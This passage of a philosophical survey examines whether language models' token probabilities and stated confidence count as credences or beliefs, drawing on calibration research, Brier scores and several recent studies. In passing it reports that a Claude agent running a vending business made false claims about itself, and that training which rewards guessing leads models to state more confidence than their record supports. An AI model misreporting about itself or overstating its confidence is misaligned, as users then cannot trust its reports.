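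A number might measure a model's credence even if it predicts the model's choices better than the correctness of its answers, since Ramsey tied credence to action. A foolish gambler's credences predict his bets much better than they predict the results. By that standard, a number that predicts whether a model will stand by its answer is a better candidate for its credence than one that only predicts whether the answer is right. But the choice to commit also depends on how bad a wrong answer would be. Models abstained less often when Kumaran removed a warning from the prompt. Ramsey separated credences from desires by varying the prizes, and a single choice between committing and abstaining can't separate them.

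### Models that reason before they answer

Many recent models write out a long piece of reasoning before they answer. The probability of the answer token is then conditional on that reasoning. The overall probability of an answer *a* to a question *q* is the sum, over every piece of reasoning *r* that the model might write, of P(*r* given *q*) × P(*a* given *q* and *r*). The answer token's probability is only the last factor, for the one *r* that the model wrote.

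Suppose a model's reasoning on a sum leads to 12 in seven tries out of ten and to 14 in the other three. After reasoning, the model gives a probability of 0.99 to the answer it reached and 0.01 to the other. Any single try will therefore show a probability of 0.99 for either 12 or 14, but the probability of 12 before any reasoning is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.70.

*Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) reports that three reasoning models, with reasoning switched on, nearly always gave their most likely answer token a probability close to 1. With little or no reasoning, the probabilities were more spread out. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tracks the probability of the final answer as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reasons through maths problems. This probability was usually close to either its starting level or its final level, so the model seems to settle on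 an answer abruptly.

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, studied models that answer questions about pictures. Reasoning raised the probability of the answer tokens whether the answer was right or wrong. They also scored how well a model's confidence ranked its right answers above its wrong ones, with 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. On maths problems with pictures, reasoning raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from about 64% to 70% but lowered the score for its answer probabilities from 0.43 to 0.22.

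Their explanation is that the reasoning reveals the answer before the model states it. To test this, they took a set of general questions about pictures and replaced every mention of the final answer in the reasoning with a blank. For the same answers, the measure rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 it had without reasoning. Blanking out the same number of random words raised it only to 0.21. So after reasoning, the answer token's probability largely measures whether the answer matches the reasoning. Similarly, a student who has worked through a problem on paper will almost certainly copy her last line as the answer, even if she suspects an earlier mistake.

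Agreement among repeated answers did better, because each try included fresh reasoning. On the maths problems, its score rose from 0.35 without reasoning to 0.68 with it. But on photographs of pets, where reasoning didn't make the model more accurate, the score fell from 0.53 to 0.26.

The rate at which a model's answers agree may not be its credence, even where agreement is a good guide to which answers are right. If 21 of 30 pupils get 12 for a sum, a teacher without the answer sheet has some reason to trust 12, but 0.7 needn't be any pupil's credence. A model that is nearly certain of 12 in some tries and of 14 in others is like Dan, who has two opposite credences about the coin.

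*CALIBER* (2026) points out that confidence before reasoning estimates how likely the model is to solve the problem, while confidence afterwards estimates how likely the answer it reached is to be right. A pupil could reasonably give 0.7 before starting a sum and 0.95 after checking her working. These are credences in different propositions, so the difference between them doesn't show that either is wrong.

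### Whether the methods track anything

Keeling and Street point out that the three methods are connected. The prompt and the temperature determine the token probabilities, which, together with the sampling method, determine how often each answer comes up, including answers such as "75%". An unusual temperature would distort all three results, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements.

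When people's statements about their confidence are unreliable, we can check them against what they do. Keeling and Street object that nobody had established a comparable link between these methods and a model's credences, so it isn't enough to reply that every way of measuring credence is imperfect, including Ramsey's, and that a rough measure is better than none. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tries to establish such a link. It treats a belief as a hidden quantity that each output reflects only roughly, estimates it from a model's responses to many prompts, and tests whether it helps predict what the model will do in new situations. Stated probabilities turned out to be relatively good measurements, especially for highly capable models. Together with the poor results for models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, this means that how well a method works may depend on the model.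 The paper judges measurements by how well they fit a model's behavior, so someone who thinks fit is only evidence of credences will say the same about the hidden quantity.

### Credence as assent

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, take a different approach. They define a model's credence in terms of its token probabilities, so there is no separate credence that the probabilities might fail to track. They call the link between the two the Minimal Assent Connection. To find a model's credence in a proposition *p*, we ask it "Is it the case that *p*?" Then we add up the probabilities of all the ways it could assent, including whole phrases such as "I couldn't agree more", and call the total as(*p*). The total for all the ways of dissenting is ds(*p*). The credence is

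cr(*p*) = as(*p*) ÷ (as(*p*) + ds(*p*))

Dividing as(*p*) by the sum of as(*p*) and ds(*p*) leaves out replies that avoid the question, such as saying that an AI can't discuss the subject. For the model in the *Fight Club* example, as(*p*) is 0.65 and ds(*p*) is 0.20, so the credence is 0.76. Keeling and Street considered and rejected a rule of the same form.

The definition handles synonyms in principle, but nobody could list every phrase that expresses agreement, so Hofweber and colleagues suggest counting only "yes" and "no" in practice. In the example this gives 0.50/0.65, or 0.77, which is very close to the value from the full definition. They leave it to experiment to determine how close the two values are for a real model.

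The definition doesn't remove the effect of temperature. With scores of 2 for "yes" and 1 for "no", the ratio is still 0.73 at temperature 1 and 0.88 at 0.5. Its supporters can use temperature 1, as Keeling and Street suggest, since they want the model's own probabilities.

They also have to choose a wording. "Is it the case that *p*?" and "Is *p* true?" are both reasonable, but if they gave 0.8 and 0.6, we would have two definitions of credence and no reason to prefer either. Kim and Kang's results are a reason to check for such differences, but they don't show how often these occur, because Kim and Kang didn't measure assent to yes-or-no questions.

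Hofweber and colleagues' definition of credence deliberately leaves out replies that describe the model's own confidence, such as "I am quite sure that *p*" or "It is doubtful", because they want to be able to ask whether a model's words match its credence. They couldn't ask this if the definition included those words. But suppose a model gives 0.90 to "It is doubtful", 0.06 to ways of saying yes and 0.04 to ways of saying no. Its credence is then 0.06/0.10, or 0.6, although it nearly always expresses doubt. Hofweber and colleagues would probably say that the model is irrational because its words don't match its credence. It seems at least as reasonable to say that the definition leaves out most of the evidence.

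A similar disagreement arises about negation. If we ask the model whether *p* is the case, and then separately whether not-*p* is, its credences might be 0.76 and 0.40. Hofweber and colleagues accept such results because they think credences that don't add up to 1 are irrational but still credences. People's credences can be incoherent too. But a sceptic can say that the mismatch comes from the different wording of the two questions and shows a flaw in the method. If we blamed the model for every odd result, we could never find evidence against the definition.

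When a model reasons before answering, its first tokens after the question neither assent nor dissent. The Minimal Assent Connection could naturally be extended to such models by counting a whole piece of reasoning that ends in "yes" as one way of assenting. The credence would then be the proportion of tries that end in "yes" among those that end in "yes" or "no", so at temperature 1 it would agree with the method of asking many times. Like that method, it may average over tries in which the model is certain of opposite answers.

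Hofweber and colleagues also note that the definition captures only what they call revealed belief. It wouldn't work for a model that could lie, because such a model might assent to something it didn't believe.

Defining credence this way doesn't fully meet Keeling and Street's request for a rationale, because the number still has to function as a credence. Hofweber and colleagues say it is natural to expect a model to be more likely to answer "yes" the more strongly it believes something. That is plausible, but it assumes we already understand strength of belief apart from the ratio. On their account of strength, the closer the number is to 1, the harder the belief is to give up in light of new evidence or when it conflicts with beliefs that have lower numbers.

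The part about new evidence describes firmness, which differed between Anna and Ben although they had the same credence. The part about conflict is closer to the truth, since someone who finds that two of her beliefs can't both be true has reason to drop the one she is less confident of. But she may keep it if she is set in her ways.

The assent ratio doesn't measure firmness either. Suppose two models each have a ratio of 0.9 for the claim that a certain museum is open on Mondays. We then add a notice to the prompt saying that it now closes on Mondays, and ask again. One model's ratio falls to 0.2 and the other's to 0.88. We could discover this difference only by asking a second time. Hofweber and colleagues might not count the notice as evidence, because they think it unclear what evidence would be for a language model that can't perceive anything. But then it is also unclear what it would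 mean for such a model's belief to be hard to give up in the light of new evidence.

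## Arguments from token probabilities to belief, and against it

Each way of measuring a model's confidence in a claim yields a number, such as 0.7. Some people conclude from such numbers that language models have beliefs, at least to some extent. Others conclude that models have no beliefs because all they do is compute probabilities. Neither inference works as it stands, but there are better arguments for both conclusions.

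### From 0.7 to being a believer

The argument for belief, reconstructed in steps, goes like this:

1. A language model gives a probability of 0.7 to the claim that Fincher directed *Fight Club*.
2. So it believes the claim to degree 0.7.
3. So it partly believes the claim.
4. So it is to some extent a believer.

Hofweber and colleagues go from 1 to 2 by defining strength of belief in terms of the probabilities of "yes" and "no". But they add the proviso "assuming we can talk about belief in the model at all", and they don't go on to 3 and 4.

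Step 1 is open to doubt. *Semantic Bayesian World Models* (2026) argues that in language models "credences attach to phrasings rather than propositions". If this is right, the 0.7 isn't a credence. A model whose probabilities stayed coherent across paraphrases and translations would be evidence against this view. Suppose we have such a model, and it gives 0.7 however we phrase the question.

"Degree" still changes meaning between steps 2 and 4. In step 2 it means how confident the model is of one claim, and in step 4 it means how far the model has beliefs at all. The change is easy to miss because "partly believes" can mean either "is less than certain" or "is a borderline case of having the belief". If the argument worked, a model that raised its probability for a claim to 0.99 would become more of a believer, and a film student who began to doubt that Fincher directed the film would become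 less of one.

We could instead validly infer directly from step 2 that the model is a believer, since anything with a credence of 0.7 is a believer. But step 2 then assumes what we wanted to show, that there is a subject whose confidence is 0.7. The rain program might print 70% without being confident of anything, so we need some other reason to think that the model has credences.

A definition can also treat a model as a believer without any argument. *Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning* (2025) uses "belief space" for the propositions that a model has absorbed from its training text or constructed itself. In one example, a model combines "fish have gills" with "swallows fly as if swimming" and comes to believe that swallows are fish. The label is convenient for research on correcting models' errors, but something can carry information without believing it.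 Hofweber and colleagues point out that we can learn about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, although the snow knows nothing about it.

### A better argument for belief

The argument improves if we ignore the 0.7 and ask what the model does with its internal states:

1. A system has credences if it has internal states that register how likely claims are to be true, and it relies on them to draw conclusions and to act, across a wide range of subjects.
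2. Some language models, or programs built on them, are systems of this kind.
3. So they have credences, and are believers.

A functionalist could accept premise 1, but Smithies would reject it because it doesn't mention feeling. People who define belief by behaviour don't need to appeal to internal states at all. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that language agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and carry out actions, have beliefs on every viable theory that ties belief to observable behaviour or to being interpretable as a believer. Many of these theories also imply that simpler systems that produce no language have beliefs, which some readers will see as a reason to reject the theories.

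Keeling and Street examine the evidence for premise 2. Language models can navigate a simulated environment by writing commands such as "move left", and then describe its layout. Credences about the layout might explain this, but Keeling and Street think the models may only have picked up patterns in language that are enough for the task. They find more promising evidence in experiments with probes, which are small networks that researchers train to tell, from a model's internal activity, whether the sentence it is processing is true. Probes do better than chance, so the activity contains information about truth. However, a probe would also succeed if the model had desires about these claims whose strength happened to correlate with their truth. And even if the model's states are like beliefs, they may not come in degrees as credences do.

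Keeling and Street concluded in 2024 that model credences were plausible but that the evidence for them was inconclusive. Goldstein and Levinstein, who mostly discuss internal representations, also call the data "not decisive". More recently, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* found it useful to describe highly capable models as holding beliefs. But it infers those beliefs from what the models write, so it supports a theory based on interpretation more than it supports premise 1.

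To argue that a model is a believer *to some extent*, we would need a scale separate from confidence. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) suggests comparing belief-like states along several dimensions, such as how far they respond to evidence, how freely they combine to produce conclusions, and how much feeling goes with them. A chess computer might estimate its chance of winning at 70%, but all its belief-like states are about chess. A language model's states cover almost every subject that people write about and can combine to produce new ideas, though it often loses what it picks up in a conversation once the conversation ends. By this kind of comparison, the language model is closer to being a believer than the chess computer is, whatever probabilities they output.

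### The argument from mere prediction

Miller's Book Review's *Machines Don't Believe. Is That Our Secret Advantage?* claims that language models "don't believe anything" and have no sense that something is wrong "beyond mere probabilities". Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, describe an argument that often lies behind such claims, which they go on to criticise. In steps, it is roughly this:

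1. A language model only computes the probabilities of next tokens, and this fully explains what it writes.
2. So we don't need to suppose that it has beliefs in order to explain what it writes.
3. So it believes nothing.

"Only computes probabilities" might mean that the model never gets beyond some degree of confidence. If that were the sceptic's reason for step 3, he would be treating a lack of certainty as a lack of belief, and "degree" would have changed its meaning again. Someone who is 0.7 confident that Fincher directed *Fight Club* may have no outright belief about it, but she is still a believer. Graded states also underlie human beliefs that don't seem graded. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* describes how the nervous system senses temperature by comparing the firing rates of nerve cells in the skin that respond to warmth with those of cells that respond to cold. The firing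 rates come in degrees, but someone who gets out of a bath because it is too hot still has a belief about the water.

More often, sceptics mean that the probabilities are about words and that computing them is all the model does. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* calls this the "architectural redundancy argument". Grzankowski and colleagues reply that it works only if explaining what the model does by prediction competes with explaining it by belief, and is the better explanation. We can explain why a woman picks up her umbrella by describing her nerve cells or by saying that she believes it will rain, and most of us accept both. So the sceptic has to either say that neuroscience shows people have no beliefs or explain why models are different.

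The explanation by prediction may not be better either. We can say that a model predicted the next token whatever it writes, so this doesn't help us anticipate what it will write. If we suppose that it believes a museum is closed on Mondays, we can expect it to tell a visitor to go on Tuesday and to warn a teacher who has planned a Monday trip. The simpler explanation is preferable only if the two are otherwise equally good. Even then, step 3 wouldn't follow from step 2, because a model could have beliefs that we didn't need to mention in explaining what it writes.

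*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) classes the claim that models are "just next-token predictors" as a misconception with some truth in it. The claim is correct about the mechanism. But if software carries out the commands a model writes and feeds the results back to it, the model can choose actions by predicting tokens. GeneGPT, a model that can query online genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a set of genetics tests, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. This shows that we can infer little about what a system can do from the fact that it only predicts tokens. It doesn't show that GeneGPT has beliefs, since the rain program with the betting account also acts on its probabilities.

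Grzankowski and colleagues grant that the sceptic has a stronger case when models report conscious experiences. Models learn from text in which people describe their experiences, so we would expect them to produce such descriptions whether or not they had experiences themselves. The same applies to what models write about their own beliefs, so a chatbot's statement that its token probabilities are its credences would be no evidence that they are. Models also make false statements about themselves. When Anthropic had a copy of Claude run a small vending business in its offices, the model wrote that it had visited an address in person and would deliver goods in a blue blazer and a red tie.

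### A better argument against belief

A more serious argument concerns what a model's internal states are for. Hofweber and colleagues develop it before arguing that it applies only to some models:

1. A false belief is defective simply because it is false.
2. A state inside a language model is defective only if it makes the model worse at predicting text.
3. So no state inside a language model is a belief.

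Someone who believes she is the head chef of a French restaurant when she isn't has made a mistake, but someone who only imagines it hasn't. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) supports premise 2 with the claim that models "aim to model the conditional distribution of tokens in text, not to evaluate truth". On this account, a model writes "Neil Armstrong" because those words most often complete the sentence. Hofweber and colleagues think that the argument holds even if a model has built up an internal picture of the world, because a simple but false picture might serve its purpose by helping the model predict text better than a true one would.

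But they think premise 2 is true only of models trained only to predict text. Further training on people's ratings can reward truthful answers, and then a false state may be defective because it is false. Connecting a model to a camera, or training it on text chosen for its truth, might have the same effect. They acknowledge, however, that raters can reward only what the raters themselves believe to be true.

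The argument may also prove too much, since similar reasoning would suggest that people have no beliefs. Natural selection favoured brains that helped our ancestors leave descendants, and a false belief sometimes did this better than a true one. Someone who took every rustle in the grass for a snake would often be wrong but would avoid most snakebites. A defender of the argument can say that human beliefs still have the function of being true, because they usually help us by being true. But an accurate picture of the world usually helps a model predict text, so the model's states could have the same function for the same reason.

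*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that, since developers train models to predict tokens, any implicit beliefs that models have are about statistical correlations between tokens. A model could then be a believer, and the 0.7 probability it gives "True" could be a credence, but only in the proposition that "True" comes next. Grzankowski and colleagues reply to this kind of argument that predicting the next word of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is both a problem about text and a problem in logic. Training a model on the first kind of problem doesn't prevent it from learning to solve the second.

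Miller's Book Review also argues against chatbot belief without relying on probabilities. A believer must have a perspective, goals of its own and something to lose, so a chatbot can't believe things any more than a cash machine can believe your bank balance. A machine that dealt only in certainties would fail this test too, but so would a monk who has no preferences, even though he thinks that it will probably rain. The essay connects belief with love, trust and risk, so it may be describing commitment to an idea, which is more than regarding something as true.

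### What researchers mean by a model's confidence

These arguments would matter less if "the model is 70% confident" were only a figure of speech. Keeling and Street argue that researchers generally mean it literally, since it sounds like a factual claim about the model and researchers support it with measurements. Researchers also say that models are confident of claims that aren't about tokens, such as who directed a film, which counts against reading the phrase as shorthand for a token's probability. The phrase could also refer to a useful number, such as a percentage that tells users how far to trust an answer, even if the model had no confidence of its own.

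However, the researchers that Keeling and Street quote want more than a useful number. Kadavath and colleagues wrote in 2022 that honest AI systems must "accurately and faithfully evaluate their level of confidence in their own knowledge". In the same year, Lin and colleagues warned that a model could give well-calibrated probabilities by imitating a well-calibrated person, which is compatible with a kind of dishonesty. Their warning makes little sense unless a model can have its own confidence, which its statements could misrepresent. In 2024, Ye and colleagues compared two models that get the same score but differ in uncertainty to two students who choose the same answer in an exam. Keeling and Street infer that researchers have in mind the same kind of mental state that people have, in a computer instead of a brain.

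The passages come from a handful of papers, and not all are so definite. Lampinen and colleagues wrote in 2022 only that a model's probabilities "can be interpreted as a kind of confidence measure". Keeling and Street allow that some researchers may not be speaking literally. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that our natural tendency to use words like "knows" and "believes" for these systems makes us more likely to overestimate how human-like they are.

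If researchers do mean it literally, they may all be wrong. Keeling and Street point out that if models have no credences, every statement about how confident a model is will be wrong, whatever number it contains. Chemists once thought that burning released a substance called phlogiston. No such substance exists, so a chemist who said that a metal contained only a little phlogiston was as mistaken as one who said that it contained a lot. Likewise, "the model is only 10% confident" and "the model is 90% confident" both presuppose that the model has some degree of confidence, though the first may sound more cautious.

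### Quasi-belief

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers offers a way to discuss what models think without first deciding whether they think. In a 2026 talk with the same title, he argued that the models we talk to are "at least quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires". A system quasi-believes something if we can interpret its behaviour, by appropriate rules, as that of something that believes it. An interpretationist would say that this is what belief is, but Chalmers uses it only to define quasi-belief and leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs.

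We can extend the idea to confidence by saying that a model has a quasi-credence of 0.7 in a claim if the interpretation that best fits its behaviour gives it a credence of 0.7. Two engineers who disagree about whether a model has a mind can then agree that it quasi-believes the museum is closed on Mondays, and test this by asking it to plan some visits. Even if models have no credences, some of what researchers say about model confidence could still be true of the models' quasi-credences.

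A quasi-belief can be strong and clear-cut, because "quasi" doesn't mean "partly". A model's quasi-credence that Paris is in France may be 0.99. A person who is certain of it quasi-believes it too, since we can interpret her behaviour as that of someone who believes it. A quasi-belief may also be a real belief, which is why Chalmers says "at least".

Some people doubt that models behave consistently enough to have even quasi-beliefs. Chalmers answers that a core of consistent behaviour is enough for us to attribute many quasi-beliefs to a model, although on some subjects it will be too inconsistent to have any.

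Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that the term covers too much. ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum built in 1966, kept asking people about themselves, so we could say that it quasi-desired to know more about them. But to Congdon, the difference between ELIZA and a language model doesn't seem to be one of degree. Chalmers could reply that ELIZA followed a few simple rules, which predict its questions better than attributing a desire to it does. He could add that a language model's behaviour supports a far richer interpretation, though that would still be a difference of degree.

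Quasi-credences also give little insight by themselves into how a model processes information, because we can establish them entirely from its behaviour. Some of the researchers Keeling and Street quote want to measure confidence because it might provide that insight.

Congdon thinks we will eventually have to decide whether a model's quasi-beliefs are real beliefs. We can predict what a model will advise a museum visitor without deciding this, but it matters more if we want to know whether a model can lie, because lying is asserting something one doesn't believe. A model might tell a visitor that the museum is open on Mondays when everything else it does fits the belief that the museum is closed then. Its statement would conflict with its quasi-belief, but whether it had lied would depend on whether it has beliefs.

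## What calibration shows

Whether or not a language model has beliefs, we can check its probabilities against the facts. A set of probabilities is calibrated if the claims given 0.8 are true 80% of the time, the claims given 0.3 are true 30% of the time, and so on. Neither good nor bad calibration shows whether a model has beliefs.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose Eva gives probabilities for ten claims. She gives 0.9 to five of them, of which four are true, and 0.6 to the other five, of which two are true. Her number was 0.1 too high for one group and 0.2 too high for the other. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average of these gaps, weighted by the share of the claims in each group:

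ECE = 5/10 × |0.9 − 0.8| + 5/10 × |0.6 − 0.4| = 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15

Perfect calibration gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0. Real forecasts take many values, so researchers sort them into ranges, and the result can depend on the ranges they choose. If someone gives 0.6 to five claims, of which four are true, and 0.8 to five others, of which three are true, the ECE is 0.2. But if we put all ten claims into one range, the average forecast and the proportion of true claims are both 0.7, and the ECE is 0.

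Felix looks at the same ten claims as Eva, six of which are true, and gives each one 0.6. His ECE is 0, so he is perfectly calibrated, but his numbers don't help us tell the true claims from the false ones. He lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher numbers to true claims than to false ones. We can measure discrimination by the chance that a randomly chosen true claim got a higher number than a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. This ranking score is 0.5 for Felix, the same as for guesswork, and 17/24, or 0.71, for Eva.

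The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, reflects both calibration and discrimination. We count a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, square the difference between that value and the forecast, and average over all the claims, so a lower score is better. Felix's score is 0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24. Eva's is 0.225, which is slightly better although she is worse calibrated.

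The Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = *b*(1 − *b*) + *C* − *D*

Here *b* is the proportion of claims that are true. *C*, the penalty for bad calibration, is the average squared gap between the forecast and the proportion of true claims in each group. *D*, the reward for discrimination, is the average squared gap between the proportion of true claims in each group and *b*. For both Felix and Eva, *b*(1 − *b*) is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Felix's *C* and *D* are both 0, while Eva's *C* is 0.025 and her *D* is 0.04. If Eva learned to say 0.8 and 0.4 instead of 0.9 and 0.6, her *C* would fall to 0 and her score would improve to 0.20. To improve his score, Felix would have to treat some claims differently from others.

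A forum post, *are language models good at making predictions*, gives an extreme example. One person always says there is a 50% chance that a fair coin will land heads, while another always says 0% or 100% and is always right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.

### From calibration to belief

Contrary to one argument, a system's probabilities can match the facts without the system having beliefs about those facts. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a card with "30%" printed on it is a perfectly calibrated forecast of rain, but the card has no beliefs about rain.

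The card doesn't distinguish wet days from dry ones, so someone might ask for discrimination as well as calibration. The rain program has both. As long as weather patterns don't change, it will rain on roughly nine in ten of the days when the program prints 90%, and on roughly one in ten of the days when it prints 10%. Weather services do something similar with much better tools. They run a computer model of the atmosphere dozens of times from slightly different starting conditions, count the runs in which it rains, and correct the percentages if they don't match the weather that follows. The forecasts get better, but few people would say that the computer model has come to believe anything.

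Such corrections are easy to make. Suppose it rains on only 80% of the days when the rain program prints 90%. An engineer could add a line of code that prints 80% on those days instead. If calibration made something a believer, this line could turn a non-believer into a believer.

A language model might also become calibrated by copying people, a possibility Lin and colleagues warn about in a passage Keeling and Street quote. A model that has read thousands of forecasts by a careful meteorologist might learn to write "80%" when she would. It would then be as well calibrated as she is, but the confidence was originally hers. Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), who are developing a rival kind of model, argue in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* that language models have learned how people express confidence, but not how often people are right when they express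 it.

The meteorologist's numbers reflect how often she is right, so a model that copies them will have the wrong confidence in its own answers if it makes different mistakes. It therefore matters whether a model's confidence matches its own record of mistakes or only someone else's.

### From bad calibration to no belief

Bad calibration doesn't rule out belief, because people are often badly calibrated and still have beliefs, including about hard questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) summarises decades of research showing that people are overconfident on average. They are most overconfident about hard questions and tend to be underconfident about easy ones, a pattern called the "hard-easy effect", which Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described in 1977.

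A more careful version of the argument appeals to Dennett's theory of interpretation, on which we start by attributing true beliefs to a system. It would then be hard to attribute any beliefs to something whose numbers had no connection with the truth on any subject. But such a system couldn't discriminate between true and false claims at all, and a system can be very badly calibrated and still discriminate well. Suppose someone gives 0.95 to every true claim and 0.85 to every false one, and half the claims are true. Her Brier score is about 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 she would get by always saying 0.5, but her ranking score is a perfect 1 because she rates every true claim above every false one.

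### Models that predict their own mistakes

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an early study of calibration in language models from the AI company Anthropic, tested models of up to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. When the prompt listed the options by letter, the largest models' probabilities for the letters were well calibrated on a wide range of subjects. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration got worse. The good results therefore showed that the models could weigh the listed answers against one another, which is easier than judging whether each answer is true.

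The researchers then had models judge their own answers. After a model proposed an answer, they asked it whether the answer was true and recorded the probability it assigned to "true". Without examples in the prompt, this probability was usually close to 0.5 and poorly calibrated. With twenty examples, it was reasonably well calibrated, and the answers that the 52-billion-parameter model rated above 0.5 were right much more often than its answers overall.

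They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. A model answered each training question thirty times, and the target was the share of right answers. On new trivia questions, the largest model's predictions were very well calibrated, with a ranking score of 0.864. On a story-completion task it hadn't trained on, it predicted a low chance of being right on almost every question, and its ranking score was only 0.606.

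Kadavath and colleagues argue that a model that is calibrated about which questions it can answer "must know something about what it knows". Calibration alone doesn't show this. A model that could answer 60% of the questions would be perfectly calibrated if it gave 0.6 to every one, as Felix did. The ranking score is better evidence, but it might only reflect how hard each question is for anyone. To check, the researchers compared two models of roughly equal ability that had learned from different text. The models were somewhat better at predicting their own right answers than each other's, so their predictions contained at least a little information about the particular model. We wouldn't expect this difference if a model merely copied the confidence of people who had written about a subject.

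### Why training produces calibration and then damages it

*GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) found that when GPT-4 had learned only to predict text, its probabilities were very well calibrated on part of a standard collection of multiple-choice questions. After further training, which included learning from people's ratings, its calibration on the same questions was much worse. More capable models were still better calibrated than weaker ones in some tests. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that, on questions from the US medical licensing exam, answers to which GPT-4 gave a probability of about 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

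Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why predicting text should lead to calibration. A model trained this way gets a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever came next. Suppose that for some kind of question it gives 0.7 to one answer and 0.3 to the other, but the first answer is right only 60% of the time. Its average penalty is −0.6 × ln 0.7 − 0.4 × ln 0.3, or 0.696. Giving 0.6 and 0.4 instead would lower the penalty to 0.673. Since this adjustment is so simple, we would expect training to have made it already.

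Adjusting the probability of an answer of several words is more complicated, because the model has to be able to predict, before it begins to write, how likely it is to end up giving that answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove parts of this explanation and conjecture the rest. The explanation implies that models trained only to predict text should be calibrated when they answer briefly, but that calibration can fail after further training or when a model writes out its reasoning.

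Researchers tested calibration by asking models the same questions many times, grouping the answers by meaning, and taking the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. They tested models from four families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, on four sets of questions. Only models trained solely to predict text were reliably well calibrated, and only when they answered in a single word or sentence.

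This explanation doesn't involve belief, so we would expect a good enough text predictor to be calibrated whether or not it had beliefs. Its calibration is therefore weak evidence of belief. But the explanation isn't evidence against belief, since a state that arises from training on text can still be a belief.

Later training makes models overconfident, perhaps partly because it rewards guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare models to students facing hard exam questions. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, then a student with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that both training and the usual tests encourage models to guess, and that the tests should be scored differently. If a wrong answer lost three points, guessing would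 raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 0.75, because 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0.

A student who guesses in an exam may have low credence in her answer, even though she writes it down without showing doubt. Likewise, if a model has credences, its confident tone may reflect how people scored its answers in training rather than how confident it is. Michael and colleagues suggest that training on ratings could also make models state higher confidence because people may prefer it.

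### Recent measurements

Michael and colleagues gave six sets of questions to eleven models released in 2024 and 2025. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their answers and were right 79% of the time. The hard-easy effect appeared here too. To vary only the difficulty, the researchers told a model a person's sex and current age and asked it to guess the age at death. The model also had to state the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and official US life tables gave the correct probability. The models stated 34.2% on average for a range of one year, when the correct figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for 20 years, when it was 92.0%. So their confidence rose with the range, but not by enough. The correlation between the stated and correct probabilities was 0.94 for the five models that reasoned before answering and 0.48 for the other six.

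The best models can do about as well as a careful person. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 unpublished four-choice questions. Some were practically unanswerable, such as what colour a certain kiosk in Madrid was on a particular day. Someone who guessed at random and always stated 25% would have an average Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, and a volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the models did worse than the random guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. A single volunteer tells us little about people in general. But anyone who thinks good calibration requires beliefs should explain why models so similar in design and training had such different scores.

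Two models can also state nearly the same confidence and differ in how often they are right. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports an example from a small quiz about reading charts. GPT-5.6 Sol stated 97.9% confidence on average and was right 97.1% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 97.8% and was right only 84.3% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was underconfident, stating 89.3% but being right as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

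Models do much worse at predicting whether they can solve research problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis for which it rated its chance of settling them as at least 50%. They excluded thirteen that were already solved or had unclear or flawed statements. For the other 87, the model's average stated chance of success was 61.7%, and it settled nine (10.3%).

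The ECE was 0.513, and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 the model would have got by saying 0.5 every time. But the model's ranking score was 0.714, almost the same as Eva's. It settled four of the 17 problems it rated at 0.75 or higher (24%), compared with five of the other 70 (7%). The model was forecasting what it could do, and mathematicians are not very good at such forecasts either. Khaitan and colleagues point out that mathematicians often spend years on problems without getting anywhere. Because the model listed only problems it rated at 0.5 or higher, the study doesn't show how good it is at recognising problems beyond it.

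### Two versions of one model

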